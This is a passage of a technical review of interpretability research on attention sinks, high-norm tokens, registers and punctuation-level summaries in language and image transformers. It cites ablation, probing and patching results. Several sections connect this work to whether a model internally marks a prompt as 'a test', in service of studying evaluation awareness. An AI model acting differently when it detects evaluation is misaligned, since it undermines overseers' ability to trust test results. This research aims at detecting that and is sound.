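Position zero and the BOS token are separate causes of a sink, and their relative importance varies between models. When Peng and colleagues removed the BOS token from Llama-3.1-8B, the sink rate at position zero fell only from 94% to 89%, and it hardly changed in the third and later layers. In Mistral-7B, the rate fell from 87% to 2%. They attribute the difference to sliding-window attention in Mistral's training, which prevented most later tokens from attending to the first.

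Peng and colleagues measured only position zero, so Mistral-7B may still have had a sink elsewhere after the collapse. Oh and colleagues found that without a BOS token, the model's massive activations appeared at the first full stop, which also drew the attention. The full stop lost its massive activations when a BOS token came before it, but both tokens had them when the BOS token came after it.

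In Mistral-7B, a BOS token doesn't always stop a delimiter from becoming a sink. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) ran the model on passages from novels. At layer 2, the vectors of the BOS token and the first line break were 614 and 712 times as long as the median token's. The second, third and tenth line breaks had vectors of ordinary length. Line breaks may behave differently from full stops, or the result may depend on the text or the layer, since Oh and colleagues looked at layer 16 and showed short examples.

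In a chat model, a sink at the first delimiter usually comes too early to store global context, because it cannot attend to the user's message that follows. The first line break is often part of the template, like position 4 in the earlier example prompt, or part of a fixed system prompt. The first full stop is often in the system prompt too.

Secondary sinks can appear much later. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for them in 11 model families by running long solutions to competition mathematics problems through each model. They counted a token as a sink if its vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the BOS token's. They found secondary sinks mainly in the larger Qwen models and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, and none in Llama-3.1, CodeLlama or Mathstral. The number per solution ranged from two or three in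 a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to over a thousand in Qwen3-32B.

In the DeepSeek model, the BOS token and the two chat-template tokens after it were sinks from an early layer. Secondary sinks, mostly digits, punctuation and line breaks, formed at positions such as 1,120 and 2,768. These tokens behaved like any other until the MLP in layer 22 turned their vectors towards the BOS token's direction. Some remained sinks for two layers and others for 22. They emerged at the depth where the BOS sink was weakest, so they may compensate for that weakness.

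Secondary sinks have the best opportunity of any sinks in the table to hold a global property, because they can come after the user's message and have many layers in which to gather information before they become sinks. It is unclear whether that information survives. A cosine similarity of 0.95 leaves up to $1 - 0.95^2$, or about 10%, of a vector's squared length outside the shared direction, which is more than enough to encode a yes-or-no fact. Which tokens become sinks also depends on the context, and clusters of future sinks were visible by layer 19. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the vectors carry facts about the input, and they call the effect of secondary sinks on generated text an open question.

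### Evidence that sinks do more than absorb attention

*Contribution Weights* argues that sinks actively suppress information, disputing the view that they do nothing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the value vectors of ordinary tokens point in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2. The value vector of the first token, which acts as the sink, points slightly the other way, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2 to the rest. Many small attention weights on irrelevant tokens would together shift the attention output in the shared direction, and the sink's value vector counteracts that shift.

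Its approximation for the length of a head's output makes this concrete. With $\alpha$ for the weight on the sink, $\lVert v_1\rVert$ for the length of its value vector, $\kappa$ for the average length of the others and $\gamma$ for the average dot product between the sink's value and theirs,

$$\lVert o\rVert \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2\lVert v_1\rVert^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}.$$

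The output can be shortest at a sink weight below $\alpha = 1$, whereas one would expect the minimum at $\alpha = 1$ if the sink merely absorbed attention. For example, with $\kappa = 1$, $\lVert v_1\rVert = 0.3$ and a cosine similarity of −0.2, so that $\gamma = -0.06$, the output is shortest at $\alpha \approx 0.88$, where the two parts partly cancel. Measurements in Llama-3.1-8B show the same kind of curve. Shrinking the sink's value vector in steps in layers 2 to 30 also raised perplexity at every step.

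This is good evidence that the model uses the sink's value, but a constant vector, like the one at the first token, can also suppress drift. Similarly, zeroing massive activations damaged the model by removing a constant. *Contribution Weights* does not report an intervention that could show that a sink stores information about the input, such as mean substitution at a sink that comes late enough to depend on the input.

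*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026) studies models that process video, audio and text together. It concludes that the sink's value acts as a "global signal", meaning a shared bias that attention adds at every position. This signal need not contain any information about the whole input, so the claim may be further from storage than it sounds.

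Experiments by Yoo and colleagues show that sinks matter. Zeroing one dimension of the sink's keys in Qwen2.5-Omni removed most of the attention to the sink and lowered accuracy on a video question-answering test from 65.8% to 61.3%. Removing single heads that attended heavily to the sink helped in some cases and hurt in others, by up to 3.9 percentage points, so such heads aren't simply inactive. Yoo and colleagues also let the sink attend to later tokens, which gave it access to the context. Its outputs barely changed, and accuracy rose by only 0.09 to 0.25 percentage points across four comparisons. If the sink normally summarized the context, this access would probably have made a larger difference.

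BOS Summary, the method from Zhu and colleagues described earlier, gets larger gains from a similar change, which lets the BOS token attend to the whole prompt at a single layer. The BOS vector takes in a weighted average of the prompt's values, and all later layers and tokens can read it as usual, without retraining. The method raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on four text benchmarks to 60.9%, compared with 57.3% for the best competing method. Results depend on the layer, which the researchers chose separately for each model and benchmark using a tenth of the data.

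This result and the earlier finding that the modified BOS vector identifies its prompt suggest that a model can benefit from a summary at the first position, although an unmodified causal model never forms one there. Once the BOS vector varied with the input, the BOS token's share of attention fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL but by only 2 in Llama-3.1-8B. Holding information seems to interfere with acting as a sink, at least in some models.

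Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) argue that sinks implement a "catch, tag, release" mechanism. In their account, a sink catches the attention of a group of tokens and tags them by adding the same vector to each, which later layers can use to pick out the group. They report that these tags carry information such as whether a statement is true.

This is compatible with causal attention even if the sink is the BOS token. Suppose the tokens of true statements give the BOS token a weight of 0.9 in some head, and the tokens of false statements give it 0.1. The head adds $0.9\,v$ to the first group and $0.1\,v$ to the second, where $v$ is the same value vector for every input. A probe on the statement's tokens could then detect whether the statement is true, but a probe on the BOS token could not. The model could mark a prompt as a test in the same way, and the information would be stored at the positions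 that attend to the sink. If the sink is a full stop after the statement, the value vector could also vary with the text.

Attention maps cannot show whether a sink serves as an empty default or a staging area for information, because both would produce the same attention pattern, as Rizwan and colleagues point out.

### Models with few or no sinks

If sinks exist because heads must place their weight somewhere, they should disappear when that need does. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving each attention head in a small GPT-2 model an extra key $k'$ and value $v'$, which the model learns during training and which belong to no token:

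$$\text{Attention} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\; k']}{\sqrt d}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ v'^\top \end{bmatrix}.$$

A head can now send its unused weight to $k'$. The model performed as well as a standard GPT-2 but had no massive activations, while a version with an ordinary sink token at the start of the input still had them. This fits the idea that a normal sink token serves as a makeshift bias, since a learned pair of constants can replace it. Gu and colleagues removed the requirement that attention weights add up to one by replacing softmax with sigmoid attention, which computes each weight independently. No sinks formed in models of up to a billion parameters.

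Gated attention keeps the softmax but multiplies each head's output by an input-dependent factor, which can switch the head off. Rizwan and colleagues summarize results by Qiu and colleagues for a 15-billion-parameter model. Without gates, the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average, and up to 83% in one layer. With gates, the average fell to 4.8%, and the largest activation fell from about 1,053 to about 94. A gate shared by all heads also shrank the activations but left the first token with 30.1% of the attention, so sinks can occur without massive activations.

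Recent large models have adopted gating. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters and a million-token context window, uses gates in its 24 full-attention layers. Its other 69 layers use linear attention, which has no softmax and compresses the past into a fixed-size state. Rizwan and colleagues say that Kimi K3's developers report benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks. They also tried gating in their own models of about a million parameters and did not reproduce the published reduction in sinks, perhaps because the models were so small.

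Sinks aren't necessarily a flaw. Peng and colleagues helped models form the position-zero sink earlier in training, and those models performed about as well as gated models and better than standard ones. One of their two methods drops the training loss at the BOS position, so the vector there doesn't have to help predict the first word and can serve purely as a sink.

Gated models could help separate a token's role as a sink from any role in storage. If a probe detects evaluation awareness at punctuation or template tokens equally well in two models that differ only in their gates, the information at those tokens does not depend on their being sinks.

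## Registers in image models and two kinds of sink

The idea that a transformer might store information about its whole input at positions with little content comes largely from image models. Their attention is usually bidirectional, so any position can gather information from the entire image. Researchers have decoded such information from these positions in several image models, but replacing it with a constant usually left the models' performance about the same.

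### Patches that hold information about the whole image

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed stray bright spots, mostly over empty background, in the attention maps of several image models. These included DeiT-III, trained on labelled images, OpenCLIP, trained on images with captions, and DINOv2, trained on images alone. The researchers focused on the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers. About 2% of its patches had output vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest.

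These high-norm patches (the norm of a vector is its length) began to stand out around layer 15. They appeared only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They tended to look almost the same as their neighbours. Darcet and colleagues measured this similarity before the first layer, so it came from the picture itself.

To test whether single patches hold global information, they then picked one random patch per image, either high-norm or ordinary, and trained a linear probe to predict the image's class from that patch's vector alone. For comparison, the table includes the CLS token, whose final vector serves as a summary of the image.

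| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Position of the patch (average distance from the truth) | 0.79 | 5.09 | – |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| Image class, ImageNet | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Image class, aircraft types | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Image class, car models | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

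A high-norm patch reveals much less about its own position and pixels than an ordinary patch does, but far more about the type of aircraft or car in the picture. Since most high-norm patches show background, this information must have reached them through attention. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, high-norm patches beat ordinary ones by only about three points. Ordinary patches also did far better than guessing, so they clearly hold global information too, at least about coarse categories.

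Darcet and colleagues propose that large models learn to recognize redundant patches, discard their local content and use them to store, process and retrieve global information. To give the models dedicated space for this, they added a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input. A register starts from the same learned vector for every image, and the researchers throw away its final vector.

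With registers, the high-norm patches disappeared in all three kinds of model. The information they held seems to have moved to the registers. In a DINOv2 model without registers, a probe on a high-norm patch identified aircraft types with 73.3% accuracy. In a version with one register, a probe on the register reached 71.1%. Probes on ordinary patches reached about 15% in both models.

The replication *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that high-norm patches in the largest DINOv2 model favour redundant areas, by a factor of about 2.5. But it also found such patches in small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, so the effect doesn't depend on size alone. In the second-largest DINOv2 model it tested, some patches drew heavy attention without having high norms. Attention sinks and high-norm tokens are therefore distinct in image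 models, as they are in language models.

### Moving the long vectors to an added token

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the long vectors to their source. In an OpenCLIP model, these vectors appear after the MLP of layer 6, and the patches that have them start to draw heavy attention right afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons, the individual units inside the MLP, were consistently very active at these patches.

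To find such neurons, the researchers marked the high-norm patches in a set of images, averaged each neuron's activation over them and kept the highest-scoring neurons: 10 for OpenCLIP and 45 for a large DINOv2 model. During a new run, they copied each neuron's highest activation to a chosen position and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The long vector then appeared at that position. The same procedure with random neurons had little effect.

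The chosen position can be an extra token that starts as a vector of zeros, which gives an existing model a register without retraining. In DINOv2, probes on this token did nearly as well as probes on the CLS token:

| Source of the vector | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS token | 85.6% | 99.4% | 93.4% |
| Added token | 84.5% | 99.1% | 93.0% |
| High-norm patch | 84.5% | 99.2% | 92.8% |
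| Register from training | 83.1% | 99.2% | 93.0% |
| Patch at the centre of the image | 73.3% | 98.0% | 88.1% |

The added token starts out empty, so any information the probe reads there came from other positions. The comparison doesn't include an added token without the redirected activations. Such a token might have gathered much of the same information through ordinary attention, so it is unclear how much the neurons help store information and how much they just produce a vector with a large norm.

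The long vector displaces local content. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, often misidentifies an object if someone writes a different word over it. In one set of such images, it made this mistake 50.5% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues moved the long vectors onto the patches that showed the word, the rate dropped to 7.5%. Blanking out the word in the picture reduced it to 7.6%.

### Whether the model needs what its registers hold

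The model might never use the information that a probe finds in a register. Jiang and colleagues tested this indirectly in OpenCLIP. When they silenced the register neurons altogether, ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each attention head a constant extra key and value, averaged over 1,000 images, and accuracy returned to 71.3%. The heads needed an extra position to attend to, but its key and value could be the same for every image.

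Consistent with this, Darcet and colleagues observed that OpenCLIP's high-norm patches stand out clearly in the keys and queries but not in the values. The matrix that produces the values appears to filter out whatever makes these patches unusual, so other positions can attend to them without receiving it.

Sun and colleagues ran a more direct test on DINOv2 models with four trained registers. At the output of every layer, they replaced each register's vector with its average over 10,000 images. Across four model sizes, ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. They concluded that registers act as learned biases.

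*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) compares four ways of replacing the registers in small versions of DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3. The table shows accuracy at classifying images and a standard score for labelling the object at each patch.

| Registers replaced with | DINOv2, class | DINOv2, objects | DINOv3, class | DINOv3, objects |
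|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unchanged model) | 67.3 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 61.7 | 25.4 | 47.6 |
| Averages over many images | 67.0 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Random noise of matching size | 67.0 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 78.6 |
| Registers from other images | 67.8 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 78.6 |

Someone who tried only zeros would have concluded that registers hold vital information about the image. Parodi and colleagues did find that probes could read the image's class from individual registers, but neither task depended on that information.

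The models may still read image-specific information from registers. If the CLS token and the patches hold the same information, replacing only the registers would change little, just as blocking one of two routes left the answers intact in the experiment with letters and panels. Using registers from other images is a harder test because it supplies wrong information. But Parodi and colleagues shuffled the registers independently at each layer, so the model never received a consistent description of one wrong image. They also caution that the result may not hold for tasks such as image generation.

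Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) take a different view of the importance of registers in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*. They split the vectors from one layer of a small DINOv2 model into separate features and found that register features mostly matched high-level concepts, while high-norm patch features matched background and texture. Removing the five most active register features reduced the similarity between the model's output vectors and the originals by 48%, but removing the five least active ones reduced it by 47%, which suggests a general disruption rather than a loss of particular content.

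Varma and colleagues also report that setting just two of the four registers to their averages lowered similarity by about 0.50. This is hard to reconcile with Parodi and colleagues, who set all four to their averages in the same public model and measured a similarity of 0.96. Sun and colleagues' results on four model sizes support the smaller effect. Varma and colleagues' finding about texture is also doubtful as a correction to Darcet and colleagues, who saw no high-norm patches in DINOv2 models this small. Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37% of patch vectors with the largest norms, which can be done in any model, even one without unusually high norms.

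Information extracted from registers can still be useful. *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) reports that registers hold useful information beyond what the CLS token captures. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, link register vectors to smooth, scene-level structure such as lighting and coarse layout. They fed this signal as extra tokens to a separate image generator, which slightly improved a standard quality score from 20.5 to 20.1 (lower is better). Because an outside classifier or generator uses the registers in these cases, the results provide little evidence about what the original model reads.

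Training can also give registers a useful function. In *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a model that processes several images together, each image has its own registers, which the model uses to collect and exchange information across the sequence. A content-free token can therefore carry input-specific information that other positions need, but a high probe score alone doesn't show that it does.

### No-op and broadcast sinks

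Attention maps alone can't distinguish an empty default from a sink that distributes information. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, separate the two by looking at the sink's value vector and at what the head writes. They call position $s$ an $\epsilon$-sink for a set of positions if each position $i$ in the set gives it nearly all its attention:

$$\alpha_{is} \ge 1-\epsilon .$$

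In a no-op sink, named after the processor instruction that does nothing, the value vector $v_s$ is close to zero, so a position that attends to the sink gets almost no update from that head. The same head can do this for some positions and do useful work for others. In a broadcast sink, $v_s$ has an ordinary size, and every position that attends to it receives roughly the same addition, $\alpha_{is}v_s$.

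A strong sink can produce a near-zero output only if its value vector is short. The head's output at position $i$ is $\alpha_{is}v_s$ plus a remainder from all other positions. These share at most $\epsilon$ of the attention, so if $V$ is the length of the longest value vector, the remainder is at most $\epsilon V$ long. If the whole output is at most $\delta$ long, then $\alpha_{is}v_s$ can't be longer than $\delta+\epsilon V$, and dividing by the smallest possible attention weight gives

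$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta+\epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $V = 5$, the limit is $0.35/0.95$, or about 0.37, so the sink's value vector can be at most about 7% as long as the longest one. The bound loosens quickly for weaker sinks. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the limit is 5.2, longer than any value vector in the example, so the bound no longer restricts the sink's value. At that strength, the other positions could cancel out a long sink value.

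Broadcasting has a different signature. Suppose $v_s = (2, 1)$ and three positions give the sink weights of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99. Ignoring the small remainder, their updates are (1.90, 0.95), (1.94, 0.97) and (1.98, 0.99), which all point in the same direction. If the updates form the rows of a matrix $O$, that matrix is approximately rank one:

$$O \approx a_s v_s^\top ,$$

where $a_s$ lists the attention weights on the sink. Fesser and colleagues measure this with the stable rank, $\lVert O\rVert_F^2/\lVert O\rVert_2^2$, which divides the total squared size of the updates by the part along their strongest shared direction. It equals 1 if all updates lie along one line, and $n$ if there are $n$ equally long updates at right angles to each other.

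A model can have this broadcast signature whether or not its update is specific to the input. Suppose one model's sink value is (2, 1) for every picture, and another's is (2, 1) for cats and (1, 2) for dogs. Both models produce updates of stable rank 1 on every picture, and both sinks have values of ordinary size, but only the second model distributes information about the picture. Stable rank compares positions within one input, so it can show that they share an update, but testing for storage requires comparing updates across inputs.

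### Two toy tasks

Fesser and colleagues built two small tasks in which they knew what the sink had to do. In the first, a single attention head received 32 random vectors and had to output zero for those with a positive projection onto a fixed direction and reproduce the others. Training consistently produced a sink with a value near zero, rather than several ordinary values that cancel out.

A variant of the task included a fixed first token that the head could use as a sink. Positions that needed no update gave this token 99.3% of their attention, and the others gave it 1.2%. Its value vector was about 125 times shorter than an ordinary one. The researchers then changed the value or the attention and measured the error, which was 0.019 in the unchanged model:

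- Setting the sink's value to zero left the error at 0.019.
- Putting an ordinary value at the sink raised it to 0.500.
- Blocking attention to the sink raised it to 0.144.

The positions were thus able to read from the sink; there was just almost nothing in it. (Swapping in the sink's value from another input had no effect either, but the token was the same in every input, so the swap couldn't have changed anything.)

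A sink also needs high match scores to attract attention from the right positions. According to the mathematical analysis, these can come either from large query and key weights along the direction that triggers the no-op, or from a vector with a very large norm at the sink. The use of large norms could be one reason for massive activations.

The second task requires broadcasting. In each input, one of 32 random vectors is the source, namely the one with the largest projection onto a fixed direction. A two-layer model must add a rotated copy of it to every position:

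$$y_i = x_i + \gamma R\,x_{j^*},$$

where $x_{j^*}$ is the source, $R$ is a fixed rotation and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The source changes from input to input, so a constant update can't solve the task. In the model that the researchers used for interventions, both layers attended strongly to the source, with average weights of 93% and 97%. They then replaced the value at the source, in one layer at a time, and left the attention weights alone.

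| New value at the source | Error, layer 1 | Error, layer 2 | Distance from the other input's source, layer 1 | Distance from the other input's source, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Zero | 4.37 | 3.07 | 6.88 | 3.15 |
| Source value from another input | 0.10 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary value from another input | 0.26 | 2.01 | 1.89 | 2.12 |

The last two columns give the error against a target that combines the original vectors with the other input's source. A low error means the model has broadcast the other input's source instead of the original one.

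The value in layer 2 carries the message, since swapping in the source value from another input there made the model broadcast that input's source. The same swap in layer 1 hardly changed the output, although zeroing the value did the most damage in that layer. Zeroing alone would therefore have pointed to the wrong layer. Swapping an ordinary value into layer 2 changed the output by about as much as the source value did, but in the wrong direction. Identifying the right layer required both swapping values between matching positions and checking which content arrived.

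### Both kinds of sink in trained image models

In large DINOv2 and OpenCLIP models, the CLS token was the main sink in early layers, and patch tokens were the main sinks in later ones. Sinks were also specific to certain heads. In one DINOv2 model, some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never did.

Fesser and colleagues plotted each sink in the largest DINOv2 model by the stable rank of its update and the length of its value vector relative to ordinary ones. The sinks formed two clusters. Most sinks in the first cluster, found in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth of ordinary length, as expected for no-op sinks. The second cluster, in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and updates with a stable rank close to 1.

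Next, the researchers changed the values and the attention weights at these sinks and measured the effect on the patches' vectors in the last layer.

| Change | No-op-like sinks | Broadcast-like sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | little effect | large effect |
| Use the head's average sink value | little effect | small effect |
| Use the sink value from another image | little effect | small effect |
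| Use an ordinary value | large effect | large effect |
| Block attention to the sink | large effect | large effect |

The first row shows that the model depends on the contribution of a broadcast-like sink but not on that of a no-op sink. The second and third rows are the most relevant to storage. A broadcast-like sink mostly adds the same vector whatever the image, and Fesser and colleagues describe this shared contribution as "largely image-invariant" in the heads they tested. This agrees with the register experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Parodi and colleagues.

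However, the swaps did have a small effect. They used other images in general, and the researchers measured the overall change in the patches' vectors. A yes-or-no fact could take up a tiny part of the sink's value and still affect a later decision.

### What registers and gating change

In the four-register version of the largest DINOv2 model, the registers drew nearly all the attention that had gone to patch and CLS sinks. They split into the same two clusters, a larger one with short values and a smaller one with values of ordinary length and rank-one updates. Registers therefore move sinks without changing what the sinks do, and a register does not necessarily store global information.

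Gates like those in the language models described earlier let a head switch off without a no-op sink. Fesser and colleagues trained four large image models, one of each type, for 50 epochs. They counted a sink whenever at least 90% of positions gave the same token at least half their attention. With gates, no-op-like sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none. The less expected effect was a rise in broadcast-like sinks from 0.09 to 3.80 per image.

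The fall in no-op sinks depends on the counting rule. If every position must give the sink at least half its attention, the ordinary model has hardly any no-op sinks to begin with. Broadcast-like sinks still increase, from 0.02 to 1.56 per image. Here, "broadcast-like" means only that the sink's value vector was at least half as long as the average of the others. The label doesn't involve checking the rank or whether the sink carries information about the image.

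Fesser and colleagues also added a separate route for shared updates. Each layer computes a weighted average of all positions and adds it back to each of them, without using any token as a hub. On the toy broadcast task, this changed almost nothing at first, because the model kept broadcasting through attention. The model switched to the new route only when the researchers added a training penalty on shared updates from attention, so giving a model dedicated space for global information does not guarantee that it will use it.

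In the gated image model, the route and the penalty together cut broadcast-like sinks from 3.80 to 0.53 per image, with little change in ImageNet accuracy (61.0% and 60.6%). Without gates, the route and penalty left even fewer sinks, but accuracy was 54.9%, compared with 60.2% in the ordinary model. The models with the extra route started training from different settings, which makes the accuracy figures harder to compare.

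### What carries over to language models

The definitions and the bound apply to any softmax attention, including causal attention, provided that the positions that attend to the sink come at or after it. The evidence about particular positions carries over less well to causal language models. A redundant patch in the corner of an image can collect information from the whole image and send it to every other patch, whereas a register in a causal language model would have to come after the text to summarize it.

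Most known sinks in language models are at the beginning of the sequence, and they look more like no-op sinks or constant biases than like tokens that carry context to other positions. The sinks in LLaMA2-7B add a shared update at every position, but its content is nearly constant. Sun and colleagues suggest that delimiters attract massive activations because they have little meaning that could be lost. Darcet and colleagues explain the location of high-norm patches in much the same way, but the two accounts differ on what the model stores there.

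Sinks that form late in a prompt, at punctuation or template tokens, are the closest counterpart to registers. Such a sink could in principle make the information "this is a test" available throughout the reply. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to swap its value between matched test and real prompts. None of the image experiments did anything like this. They mostly looked for an image's class, which the CLS token also represents well, and a model may handle a fact about its own situation quite differently.

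A probe trained at one kind of position may also work poorly at another. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that if a model takes its global information from registers instead of patches, the registers and patches may represent that information differently. In a language model, a direction that separates tests from real use at content words might therefore fail at a delimiter that stores the same information.

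The gating result makes it harder to compare language models with and without gates. The drop in attention described earlier for a gated 15-billion-parameter model concerns only the first token. If language models respond to gating as these image models did, sinks with ordinary values could appear at other tokens, including tokens late enough to hold information about the prompt.

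## Punctuation and newlines as summaries of earlier text

In a causal model, a full stop is a convenient place to store a summary because it is the first position with access to the whole sentence before it and has little meaning of its own to represent. Attention heads can copy facts about the sentence there, and later positions can read that one vector instead of every word. Language models do this with some facts, but how much they depend on it varies between models. Most of the evidence concerns the phrase or sentence just before the punctuation, not the whole input.

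For example, in the sentence "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible," a head in an early layer attends from the comma to "hates" and adds negative sentiment to the comma's residual stream. In a later layer, a head at some later word attends to the comma and copies the sentiment. Later words can also still attend directly to "hates".

### Sentiment at commas and full stops

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found this behaviour in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models. They showed that a single direction in the residual stream captures much of the difference between positive and negative text, then traced how sentiment reached the model's answer.

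GPT-2 small had to complete prompts such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is". Some attention heads at the last position read the adjective and the verb directly. Two other heads copied the sentiment to the second "movie", and the last position also read it from there, so a summary can be stored at an ordinary noun as well as at punctuation.

Punctuation mattered more in a harder task for Pythia-2.8b. Each prompt described how two people feel about parties, placed them both at a gala and ended with, for example, "John feels very". The test measured how strongly the model preferred "excited" to "nervous" as the next word. Important attention heads attended mainly to the comma after John's preference, and less to the words of the preference. They copied information from there to the second "John" and to "feels", where later heads used it.

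Tigges and colleagues measured the commas' contribution with activation patching, replacing value vectors with those from a prompt that had the opposite preference. They froze the attention weights so that the model couldn't attend less to the altered commas. Flipping the whole phrase, including its comma, reduced the model's preference for the correct word by 75%. Flipping only the words before the comma reduced it by 38%, and flipping only the commas by 37%, so about half of the effect came through the commas. Freezing the weights isolates the information held at the commas, but it leaves out any influence of sentiment on where the heads attend.

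The researchers then ended each preference with a full stop and followed it with irrelevant sentences, for instance about a red hat. They compared the effect of flipping the full stop with the effect of flipping the words before it.

| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of the full stop relative to the words |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

At the longest distance, 22 tokens, the full stop mattered 15% more than the phrase it followed. If the trend continues, a cue near the start of a long prompt could reach later tokens mainly through summaries. But a typical agent's prompt is thousands of tokens long, and the trend might level off.

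The effect also appears in real text. Tigges and colleagues took one-sentence film reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly, then removed information from the vectors.

| What the researchers removed | Accuracy | Fall in preference for the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | – |
| Sentiment direction at every token | 62% | 71% |
| Sentiment direction at commas only | 82% | 18% |
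| Everything specific to the review at commas (mean substitution) | 81% | 17% |

Removing random directions changed both measures by less than 1%. The later version of the paper, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Hollinsworth, Tigges and colleagues, 2024), describes the comma effect as close to half of the total. That is true for accuracy (18 of 38 points), but the commas account for only about a quarter of the effect on the model's preference (18 of 71). Preference is probably the better measure, because accuracy changes only when the model's predicted label for a review changes. The last two rows are almost the same, so nearly all the information the task needed from the commas lay along the sentiment direction.

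Punctuation also seems to summarise whether a statement is true. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) gave LLaMA models a list of statements labelled true or false, followed by an unlabelled one such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada." Patching the vectors at the statement's last word and its full stop changed whether the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE". This behaviour depended more on context in the largest model.

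Full stops are also convenient for probing because sentences with different last words can end in the same token, as *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) points out. The choice of punctuation mark may matter little. When *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* replaced a final colon with a full stop, the truth direction stayed almost the same, especially in later layers.

### What a decoder can recover

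A full stop's vector can hold far more than a single fact such as sentiment or truth. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to rebuild the preceding text from that vector. They did this at five depths in seven models, including Llama-3.1-8b, Qwen3-14b and GPT-OSS-20b. The reconstruction was always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet." It typically matched the original word for word more than 85% of the time for lists of three to five nouns, and more than 50% of the time for complex sentences.

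Eighty nouns and 16 verbs can form about 100,000 simple sentences, so the vector holds more than 16 bits of information about the sentence. A yes-or-no fact such as "this is a test" takes one bit, so the vector has enough capacity to store it.

However, the simple sentences were fully recoverable even after the first layer. A single round of attention mixes value vectors from all the earlier words into the full stop, and a good decoder can apparently separate them again. Recovering the sentence therefore doesn't show that the model builds a summary for later use. McCoy and colleagues also note that a newly trained decoder read the information, not the language model itself.

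In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) could identify a sentence's subject, verb and object from its full stop using only linear probes in Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. The probes read the last layer's vectors, which no other position can use. In a separate patching experiment, the models had to repeat the subject of the first sentence at the end of the second. Patches worked at the subject word in early layers and at the last token in late ones. Zhang and McCoy describe no intermediate stage where the full stop mattered, although patching one position at a time can miss information that reaches the last token by two routes.

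Other tokens also hold information about earlier text. McCoy and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS's vectors with approximations built from a simple formula, and the model performed best when each token's vector encoded that token and all the earlier ones. Editing the vectors at a single word usually changed which word the model acted on, but was much less effective at changing the word's role in the sentence, because the sentence structure was spread over many positions.

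Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, compared kinds of tokens directly. For each token, they combined its vectors from all layers into one vector $e_i$ and trained a copy of the model to reproduce the text before it. The score is

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}\mid e_i),$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}$ are the earlier tokens. A low score means that the vector makes the earlier text easy to reconstruct. In passages from Wikipedia, punctuation and determiners (words such as "the") had the lowest scores in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Nouns had some of the highest.

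Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that models use these minor tokens to aggregate context. But "the" usually opens a phrase, so it is an odd place to store a summary of that phrase. The vector at "the" or a comma may hold context simply because it has little else to represent, whereas a noun's vector has to represent the noun.

### Whether models need the punctuation

Razzhigaev and colleagues then deleted tokens from the prompts of two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong scatters the relevant facts through up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text. In one condition, they deleted all punctuation. In another, GPT-4o deleted only the punctuation and common function words that it judged unnecessary for the meaning. The table shows accuracy in percent.

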